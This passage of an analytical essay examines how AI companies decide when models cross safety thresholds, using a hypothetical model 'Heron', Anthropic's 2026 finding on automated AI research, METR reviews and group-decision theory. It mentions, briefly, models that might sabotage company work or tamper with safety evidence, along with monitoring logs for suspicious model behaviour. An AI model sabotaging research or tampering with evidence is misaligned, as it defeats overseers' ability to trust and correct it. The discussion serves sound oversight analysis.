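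If the chief executive alone signs off on a release, everyone knows whom to blame, which is harder when a committee has voted. A company could argue that this makes a separate risk owner unnecessary. I think this is half right about accountability, but it ignores the pressure on the chief executive, who also answers for revenue and the launch date. The owner of the biological risk would have only that risk to manage and an obvious duty to object, but would be little more than an adviser without the power to delay a launch.

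### One model, three procedures

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron. It scores high enough on tests of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons that the testers treat the relevant threshold as crossed. The filter meant to block dangerous questions works in English, but nobody has finished testing it in other languages. The engineers want six more weeks, but the launch is in ten days.

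This example assumes that Anthropic published its last Risk Report two months ago. Because Heron is significantly more capable than earlier models, the company has to publish an analysis of it, but it can do so even if Heron's filter is unfinished. However, in the policy's table of planned safeguards, Anthropic commits to keeping filters "at least as robust" as its first generation, called Constitutional Classifiers. If Heron's filter is weaker than those, the launch should stop.

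Whether it does stop depends on the officer, who might decide that gaps in other languages make the filter weaker, or that strong results in English make up for them. The engineers might also put an older, finished filter on Heron, which could actually meet the standard. The table can also be read more loosely. A footnote describes it as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and elsewhere Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". On that reading, Anthropic could launch with a weaker filter and disclose it later, though it also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

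If Heron's team instead argues that rival models already give the same help, release becomes harder because the board and the trust may then have to approve it.

At OpenAI, Heron would run into problems sooner. The automated test results would send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which would probably classify it as High for biology, the lower of the two thresholds. A model at that level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The Safeguards Report would have to list the missing tests, so the group would most likely ask for them or suggest offering Heron only to trusted customers for now. The chief executive would then decide whether to release it. The rule about safeguards is strict, but the chief executive judges whether Heron meets it and may accept the remaining risk with a written justification. If the launch goes ahead, only the board can reverse it.

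At Google DeepMind, Heron would have reached the alert threshold, and its team would need a safety case before general release. The team would struggle to show that the filter works while a large part of the testing is missing, so the council reviewing the case should block the release. It could still find the case adequate if, for example, the team agreed to block other languages until the tests were done. That might be a good decision, but nobody outside the company would know which council had made it or whether anyone had disagreed.

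Meanwhile, employees could probably use Heron at all three companies. Anthropic's duty to report on internal models no longer covers biology. OpenAI requires strong security for a model at this level, but requires safeguards against biological misuse only before external deployment. Google DeepMind's internal reviews cover models that could speed up AI research, but Heron's strength is in biology.

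## How a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

In the Heron example, the testers agreed from the start that the model had crossed a threshold. In practice, whether a model has crossed one is often the hardest question, and a company has to answer it before any of the sign-offs apply.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why a rule can't settle every case by itself. If a town bans vehicles from its park, the ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of clear cases and a margin of doubtful ones, and whoever applies the rule has to choose how to treat the doubtful ones. Hart called this the open texture of rules.

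Hart traced the doubt to the limits of the people who write rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they missed. The town wanted a quiet park, but it had never considered how much quiet it would give up so that children could drive toy cars. This problem is severe for AI companies because they wrote their thresholds for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for example, is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. The disputes are about models that fall between the clear cases, such as a model that can't write a coherent paragraph and one that would be over the threshold because it had coached a biology student through making a real weapon.

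Open texture means that somebody at the company will have to use judgement near the threshold. Some answers there are still better than others, and a company can be plainly wrong. Hart himself thought that rules constrain decisions, and he argued against people who thought that judges simply do as they like.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to keep adding 2, gets it right up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed the point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). If you have never added a number as large as 57, your past answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in those answers makes 125, rather than 5, the correct response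 to 68 + 57.

In the same way, a company's past decisions about thresholds do not determine its next one. If Anthropic finds that successive models are below a threshold, those findings fit many different ideas of where the threshold lies. Kripke's argument applies equally to arithmetic, where it doesn't make every answer to a sum acceptable, so it is not a special objection to safety policies. His own answer was that people count as following a rule when their responses agree with those of their community. Millions of people can check a sum, but in the main dispute of 2026 only Anthropic's staff and a few outside evaluators had seen most of the evidence, and they did not all agree.

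Drafters can narrow the doubtful margin by being more precise. A speed limit is a precise rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a broad standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is whether somebody works out what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. Precise rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often. By that reasoning, capability thresholds should be standards, because there are few frontier models and each one is different. But the people who would interpret the standard afterwards, like Raz's tired investor, are badly placed to judge, because their company has a model ready to launch.

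### Not shown safe, not shown dangerous

Anthropic had ruled out that any of its earlier models had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. When it released the model in May 2025, it therefore activated the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. These include filters on dangerous questions and answers, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights.

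That was enough under the policy in force at the time. Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the company couldn't show this, the stronger safeguards applied, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that compelling evidence of high risk was still lacking. During that time, Opus 4 and its successors had been "not shown safe" but also not "shown dangerous". A model is not shown safe when the tests no longer give good grounds for believing that it is below the threshold, and shown dangerous when someone has good evidence that it is above. A model that meets only the first condition could be on either side of the threshold, so what happens to it depends on which finding the rule requires.

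The gap is wide in biology, where testers have to rely on easier substitutes for the real task. In hacking, they can let a model attack real software on an isolated network and see whether it succeeds. That probably helps explain why OpenAI took only weeks in 2026 to go from saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold to confirming that it had.

Anthropic handled the same kind of uncertainty differently when the danger was AI that automates AI research. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not treat the model as having crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk that the model might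 sabotage the company's work, because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document. This was a sensible compromise, though less cautious than the one Anthropic had made for biology.

In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but not with how Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.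 METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could replace the researchers, a possibility Anthropic had missed.

### What counts as doubling

By then, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to also cover faster research. Version 3.0 of its policy, from 24 February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities and said the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy.

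That reading fits the original words better, but the alternative would have been much easier to reach. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for capabilities to improve at twice the old pace. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Labour has to speed up by even more, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but if she is even roughly right, a company whose researchers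 had become twice as productive would be far from the threshold Anthropic chose.

The current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic to determine that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers for at most five times the cost. The other is what it calls "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

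- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or more computing power.
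- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, together a ninefold improvement. A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

These criteria are far more precise than "dramatic acceleration" alone, but they still require judgment. Somebody has to decide which past years count as free of significant help from AI and how to measure capabilities as a whole. Automation need only be a plausible explanation, and further acceleration must seem likely, but Anthropic doesn't say how confident it must be of the doubling itself, so somebody has to decide that too.

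### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered its models as of 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the report's public finding that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

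METR read a private version of the report under an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

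In Anthropic's example, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold improvement in a year, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. "Less than 2" accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold, which is not what the private version implied.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These positions are compatible, because something can be plausible and still less likely than not. If Anthropic had used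 the standard it applied to biological weapons in 2025, plausibility would have been enough to trigger the stronger requirements.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One input was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table uses the figures that Brinsa reports to show how uncertain the estimates were.

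| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators, as of 15 July |
| Anthropic, private report | Just below 2, plausibly above | The same period, with more of the evidence |
| METR, from the private report | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
| METR, benchmark analysis | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores since October 2025 |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores, analysed differently |
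| METR, overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Benchmarks and evidence that Anthropic redacted |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the effect of choosing which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) The choice of starting point also matters, because Anthropic's fairly slow progress before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

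METR also had to decide how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated it as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

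Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, compared the published findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. This reading is reasonable, because the policy's test is whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, and METR's best estimate was a doubling, mostly caused by AI. The strongest objection is that METR's baseline may not have been the one in the policy. Anthropic must also compare current progress with its fastest extended stretch without significant help from AI. If that stretch was faster than METR's baseline, the average for 2024 and 2025, progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice Anthropic's.

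Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote in a post that Brinsa quotes that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding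 the threshold.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the later statement is about where the research is heading. But anyone who read only the system card would have missed the more important finding, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

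There is a good argument for counting expected progress, because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for the scores may act too late. Anthropic had just admitted to missing an acceleration in this way. Counting expected progress was also the more cautious choice, since Anthropic could have counted only observed progress and kept reporting that it was below the threshold.

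But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models. They therefore can't tell whether Anthropic had learned something new in early November or had looked again at evidence it already had. The announcement was also not purely against Anthropic's interest, because some investors might like the idea of a company whose research is speeding up.

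### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic sets out what it plans to do at this threshold and recommends much more demanding measures for the whole industry. It plans to complete ambitious security projects and reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will systematically assess how its models tend to behave, partly by examining their internal workings. It will also make its internal search for ways around its safeguards more effective than the search by outsiders it pays to do the same job. Risk Reports must describe progress on all of this, and at least one disinterested outside expert must review them.

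Anthropic had started much of this work before it met the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April, and by October it had outperformed the outsiders at breaking its biological weapons filters. Some of the rest is new and probably difficult, especially the logging. But the policy's list gives no dates, and nothing on it requires Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model.

The industry recommendations would require much more. A developer would have to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use its products or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The developer would also have to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so, and argue that its models had no dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility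 that the models had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic recommends all this but has not committed to doing it alone.

It is also unclear whether meeting the threshold in this way triggers the rule on full outside reviews, which covers only models that can automate AI research. In November, Anthropic based its finding on models it had not yet built, and had just written that its newest released model did not qualify. One could read the rule as already applying, or as applying only once Anthropic identifies a particular model that meets the threshold.

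Later in November, Anthropic delayed its next large training run, a decision announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The policy had not required the delay. Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, even if no rule requires it.

### A new line for biological weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". On 26 May 2026, the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

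Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that could use the model to design and deploy a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. If the best AI models were those of 2023, the same team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this.

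The fixed date is an improvement, because if testers compared each new model with the one before, every step could look small and the company might never reach the threshold. The text is also more concrete than "substantially improve", because it specifies the team and the obstacle. It is harder to judge whether the threshold is stricter. It covers private teams as well as states, but it requires the model to replace a specialist, so a model that only made such a team much faster might have crossed the 2025 threshold but not this one. Testing is no easier, because no laboratory can safely check whether a model is as good as a world-leading expert at designing a new pathogen.

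In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the revised threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If a later model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses and to share what it learns about the most worrying threats with policymakers.

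### Numbers or arguments

A numerical trigger commits the testers before they know the result, but it does little to constrain a company that can change the tests. Anthropic's 2023 pause rule set its trigger at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had replaced those tasks with others it considered better. It had not amended the policy first, although it accepted that the policy could be read as requiring this. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, and the new tasks may well have been better.

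The doubling rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on a particular test. Because Anthropic had named a number, METR could also show that "less than 2" understated the private figures. If the threshold had been "much faster progress", the two organisations could have disagreed indefinitely about what "much" meant.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed tests. It reasons that nobody can yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should have to make a strong case for safety using the best evidence available at the time. This is probably right about the science, since a list of tests written in 2023 would be of little use for assessing a model from late 2026. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks that outside bodies should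 eventually judge the arguments. METR's review of the staff survey supports the case for outside judgment. METR accepted the company's conclusion but considered its evidence inadequate, and it took an outsider with access to other evidence to judge the two separately.

A company could also use a number to decide when it has to make an argument and what happens if the argument fails. For example, Anthropic could promise to act as though it had met the research threshold whenever its range of plausible estimates reached 2, unless it could show that the true figure was lower. Under that rule, it would have had to act by August, because it had privately said that a figure above 2 was plausible.

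Such a rule would produce false alarms. With estimates as uncertain as METR's, the plausible range could reach 2 when the true figure was only 1.5. A false alarm does fairly little harm if the company only has to keep better logs and strengthen its security, and that work will be useful later anyway. But if the company has to stop training, it could lose months, and everyone involved would have a strong reason to argue the estimate down. This suggests setting an early, cautious trigger for minor measures and requiring stronger evidence for disruptive ones. Anthropic notes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after it announced that it had met the existing threshold, Anthropic still listed the July text as its current policy, with no such thresholds added.

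## Whether a company can hold a commitment

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, its employees still disagreed about how much AI had sped up their work. The company stated one conclusion that some of its employees probably did not share. Safety policies similarly set out what "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" will do without naming anyone who intends to do it. It matters whose commitment a policy is, because some of the people who approved the text will have left before anyone has to act on it.

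### Whose commitment it is

One long-standing answer is that only individual people can make commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces this view to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that groups cannot think or form intentions. In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames people for what others did. If they are right, "Anthropic will pause" is a loose way of describing what certain managers intend.

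Peter French disagreed, arguing that a company differs from a crowd because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which position and rules by which people recognise a decision as the company's. On this view, the company releases a model when the people with authority to approve the release sign the right document, but if an engineer puts it online without telling anyone, only the engineer has released it. Critics object that real decisions often bypass the chart. French's view is also awkward for safety policies, because if following company policy is part of what makes a decision the company's own, a launch that breaks the policy might not seem to be the company's act at all. The best reply is probably that the launch is still the company's act, because a chief executive who approves it is using the powers of the position, even if misusing them.

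List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members, and that this isn't mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, an agent must represent how things are, have motivations, and be able to act on both. A company that tests its models, wants to avoid a catastrophe and delays a launch because of a bad result seems to qualify. Matthew Baddorf objects that a company isn't conscious, so it has no mind and isn't the right thing to hold accountable. Kenneth Silver replies that a group doesn't need a mind if it is sensitive to reasons and can act on them. Silver's criterion suits a safety policy well, because one can ask whether the company would have acted differently if the test results had been worse.

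Margaret Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from what people owe each other. If José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops, Marta can demand that he keep going and rebuke him if he doesn't. It is not obvious that a passer-by could do either. Gilbert explains this difference by a joint commitment. People form one by openly expressing their readiness for it, so that all of them know. Unless they have some other understanding, none of them can cancel it alone. They also don't have to want what they are committed to. An engineer who privately thinks biological weapons filters are a waste of time can still be jointly committed to building them, and colleagues can complain if the engineer doesn't.

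This partly answers Hobbes, who thought that anyone bound only to himself is not bound. If Gilbert is right, the members of a group are bound to one another. Thousands of employees rarely agree on anything openly and together, but on Gilbert's account people can agree in advance to let one person's decisions commit them all. If a company's staff have accepted the board in that role, the board can commit them to a safety policy and presumably also release them from it. The parties can also build an exit into the commitment. In another of Gilbert's examples, Patty and Fred walk up Fifth Avenue together only for as long as it suits them both, so Patty does Fred no wrong by stopping. A safety policy that the company may revise at any time looks more like Patty and Fred's walk than José and Marta's.

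Like the passer-by, members of the public are not party to the commitment unless the company has also made an agreement with them. Gilbert's account therefore explains well why a safety researcher might feel betrayed when managers drop a rule, but it is much weaker at explaining why a member of the public should.

Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) describes how one person's act can count as an organisation's. When a spokesperson makes a statement in the right conditions, people take the organisation to have announced something, and when a corporation's lawyers file the papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy. Ludwig is sceptical about group agents and thinks that whatever an institution does comes down to what individuals do, often in roles that other people recognise. On this view, a company's commitment would be shorthand for a set of people with certain powers and duties. This is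 simpler than List and Pettit's picture, and it has a practical advantage because it directs attention to who holds those powers and duties.

### A release that most officers oppose

A company cannot keep to a policy unless it can judge whether the policy's conditions hold. This is harder than it sounds, even if everyone involved is honest and reasons well.

Suppose three officers decide on releases by majority vote. The policy allows a release if and only if testing was adequate and the remaining risk is acceptable.

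| | Was testing adequate? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the model if the officers vote on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results, but withholds it if they vote on the release itself. The outcomes differ even though no officer has changed their mind or made a mistake. If the officers take all three votes, the company will have found that the model meets every condition for release and also that it should not be released.

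Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that it can arise whenever a group votes on connected questions, and calls it the discursive dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the purchase, yet two of the three answer yes to each question. If the release policy had a third condition, such as secure weights, the officers could in the same way release a model that they all wanted to hold back.

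Whoever decides what the officers vote on can therefore decide the outcome, at least when opinions divide like this. If a policy requires every condition to be met, a vote on the release itself is always at least as cautious as separate votes on the conditions. Anyone who votes for release must agree that every condition is met, so a majority for release guarantees a majority for each condition. But each condition can win a majority even when release does not, as with officers A, B and C.

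When a rule joins its conditions with "or" rather than "and", voting on each condition is more cautious than voting on the result. Suppose the company may release a model if its filter is robust or if rival models already give the same help. Reviewer A accepts only the first ground, B accepts only the second and C accepts neither. Two of the three favour release, although neither ground has a majority. Escape clauses often take this form, so a company that wants to be careful with them should require a majority of reviewers to agree on a ground, not just on the result.

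The order of the votes can matter too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group first considers what a model can do, then whether the safeguards are good enough. If a group decided each stage by majority vote and did not reopen it, a member who doubted the tests but was outvoted would have to judge the safeguards as though the tests had been sound. A final vote on the whole release would let that member take those doubts into account.

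Voting only on the release can also leave the company without a reason to give for its decision. In the example, most officers think the testing was fine and most think the risk is acceptable. If the engineers asked what to fix, the company could only pass on B's complaint and C's complaint, each of which the other two officers reject.

### What a group has to give up

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can, if it has to meet three conditions that sound reasonable:

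- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of opinions the members might hold, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and fit together logically.
- *Anonymity*: it gives everyone's opinion the same weight, so the result would be the same if two members swapped opinions.
- *Systematicity*: it decides each question only from the members' opinions on that question, and in the same way for every question.

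The group's judgements must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed, meaning that the group takes a position on every question, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. According to the theorem, no method of combining opinions can meet all these conditions for a group of two or more that has to judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

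The three officers show why. A and B accept that testing was adequate, A and C accept that the risk is acceptable, and B and C accept that the model fails at least one condition. If every person and every question gets the same treatment, only the number of supporters can matter. Each statement has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must still take a position on whether the model fails a condition, so it has to accept that the model meets both. But that implies that testing was adequate, which the group did not accept. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds or unanimity doesn't help either.

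Every group that stays consistent has therefore given something up, knowingly or not. It could give up universal domain by getting its members to think more alike, though they don't have to agree completely. If the officers differed only in how cautious they were, one could line them up from boldest to most cautious, and the majority would always side with the officer in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. The majority's opinions can become inconsistent when officers worry about different things, as B and C do, but that difference is usually the reason for putting different experts on a panel.

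Giving up anonymity means letting some people's judgement count for more than others'. List and Pettit think company directors often have this role implicitly, with the job of stopping the company from contradicting itself, and that shareholders can revolt if they do it badly. OpenAI's procedure is an explicit version of this, since a group advises and the chief executive decides. One person can easily be consistent, but the company's judgement is then only as careful as that person's.

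A group gives up systematicity when it votes on some questions first and works out the rest from the answers, as the officers do if they vote only on the conditions. The officers have to agree on which questions come first, but they may disagree. One officer might reason from good tests to an acceptable risk, while another might be so sure the model is dangerous that they conclude the tests must have missed something.

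The remaining practical option is to give up completeness and leave some questions undecided. With three connected questions, the group stays consistent if it accepts a statement only when more than two-thirds of its members do. For three officers this means all of them, and in the example they would reach no finding on anything. List and Pettit expect a group like this to get very little done, which is a serious objection for a government or a club. It is less serious for a release procedure, because a company can decide in advance that a model without approval stays where it is. Anthropic's requirement that two executives approve a release plan may work this way. (A group could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from its own judgements, but then those judgements could hardly guide what it does.)

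The same problem can build up over months. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut everything else. Similarly, an AI company might promise in January to have outsiders test every model, in June set a launch date, and in September learn that the testers can't finish by then. A majority could have sincerely supported each decision. To hold a commitment, then, a company needs somebody who compares new decisions with old ones and can get one changed when they conflict. This makes the company's position consistent, but the company may still fail to act on it, which philosophers compare to weakness of will.

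A sceptic like Ludwig can accept all of this, because three people voted under a rule that somebody wrote, and no further agent was involved. The theorem implies that one can't work out the company's position just by polling its members on each question, without also knowing the procedure.

### When the people change

David Cooper pointed out that a group can survive changes in its membership, since it doesn't need any particular set of people. Companies are unusually durable groups. Pettit explains in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* that shareholders can sell their shares if they find a buyer but can't take back the money they put in, so the company keeps its assets when its owners change. Its contracts also stay in force when the chief executive changes. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, appointed two interim chief executives in turn and took Altman back,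 all within five days, and the company's obligations to its customers stayed the same.

If a company is an agent in its own right, it is easy to explain why a promise still binds it after its members change, because the same agent made the promise. This is harder for individualists to explain. On Ludwig's account, the US Supreme Court is the group of everyone who ever serves on it, and what it does at a given time is what its justices do then. That explains how the court can act in different centuries, but not why today's members of an institution should keep a promise they never made. The natural reply is that people who take a job accept the duties that come with it, as a club's new treasurer has to pay last year's bills.

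The treasurer, though, has bills that a court would enforce. A new chief executive who inherits a voluntary safety policy could sincerely regard it as a statement of what the previous management intended. As long as the text stands, the company has still published a rule, and the new chief executive can follow it, amend it or break it. Buyers of the company's shares are in a similar position. They have bought into a company with a certain policy, and also into its power to revise that policy. (Whether they can make it do so depends on who controls the votes.)

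A company can lose the people who would insist on a commitment more easily than it can lose the commitment itself. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team's computing budget had never come close to the promised share. The departures did not cancel the pledge, which OpenAI had made in its own name, and the shortfall had begun while the leaders were still there. But the leaders and their team had the most reason to demand the computing power and could best see whether it arrived. In Gilbert's terms, OpenAI still had the commitment but had lost the people who, like Marta, would have complained about it.

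### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named a related difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to find anyone who is responsible for the result.

Suppose the company in the earlier example releases Heron before anyone has finished testing its filter in languages other than English. The testers report their results accurately. The filter team mentions the gap, and the staff who write the risk assessment reduce it to one sentence. The officer in charge relies on the assessment, the chief executive relies on the officer, and the board receives the file a week after the launch. Someone then uses Portuguese to get Heron's help with a weapon. Everyone followed the procedure, and each person can point to someone else who was better placed to stop the release.

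Anthropic's public "less than 2" estimate of August 2026 may be a milder version. Anthropic gave its best guess and METR kept to its agreement on redactions, but readers still got the wrong idea of how close the company was to its threshold.

An auditor who checks only whether people followed the procedure will find nothing wrong in either case. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and what they knew or should have known, and he did not accept a place in a long chain as an excuse. He was not satisfied with two common remedies, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. With Heron, his approach would mean looking at whoever shortened the warning and the officer who didn't ask what it meant.

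Each person involved may still have made only a small, forgivable mistake. In that case, the fault may lie with the people who designed the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Virginia Held's argument that even strangers who watch an attack can be to blame for not organising themselves to stop it, if they could have done so. Executives have much less excuse, because they already have an organisation and chose who in it would see the warning.

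### Whether the company's name shields its managers

If the commitment belongs to the company, managers may be able to avoid personal responsibility for breaking it. Garrett (1989) examines the thesis, defended by Patricia Werhane and Peter French, that a corporation sometimes bears responsibility that nobody can redistribute, even in principle, to the individuals involved. Garrett notes that this thesis has political appeal because critics of business would have a legitimate target for their outrage, while its defenders could still insist that the individual managers were innocent. It would presumably appeal to managers too, since after a bad release the company might pay a fine at its shareholders' expense while the people who approved the release kept their jobs.

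The objection assumes that blaming the company leaves less blame for the people in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Pettit answer that a group and its members can control the same action in different ways. The company arranges things so that somebody will probably launch the model on time, and a particular executive launches it. Neither one's role excuses the other, just as hiring a burglar doesn't make the burglar innocent.

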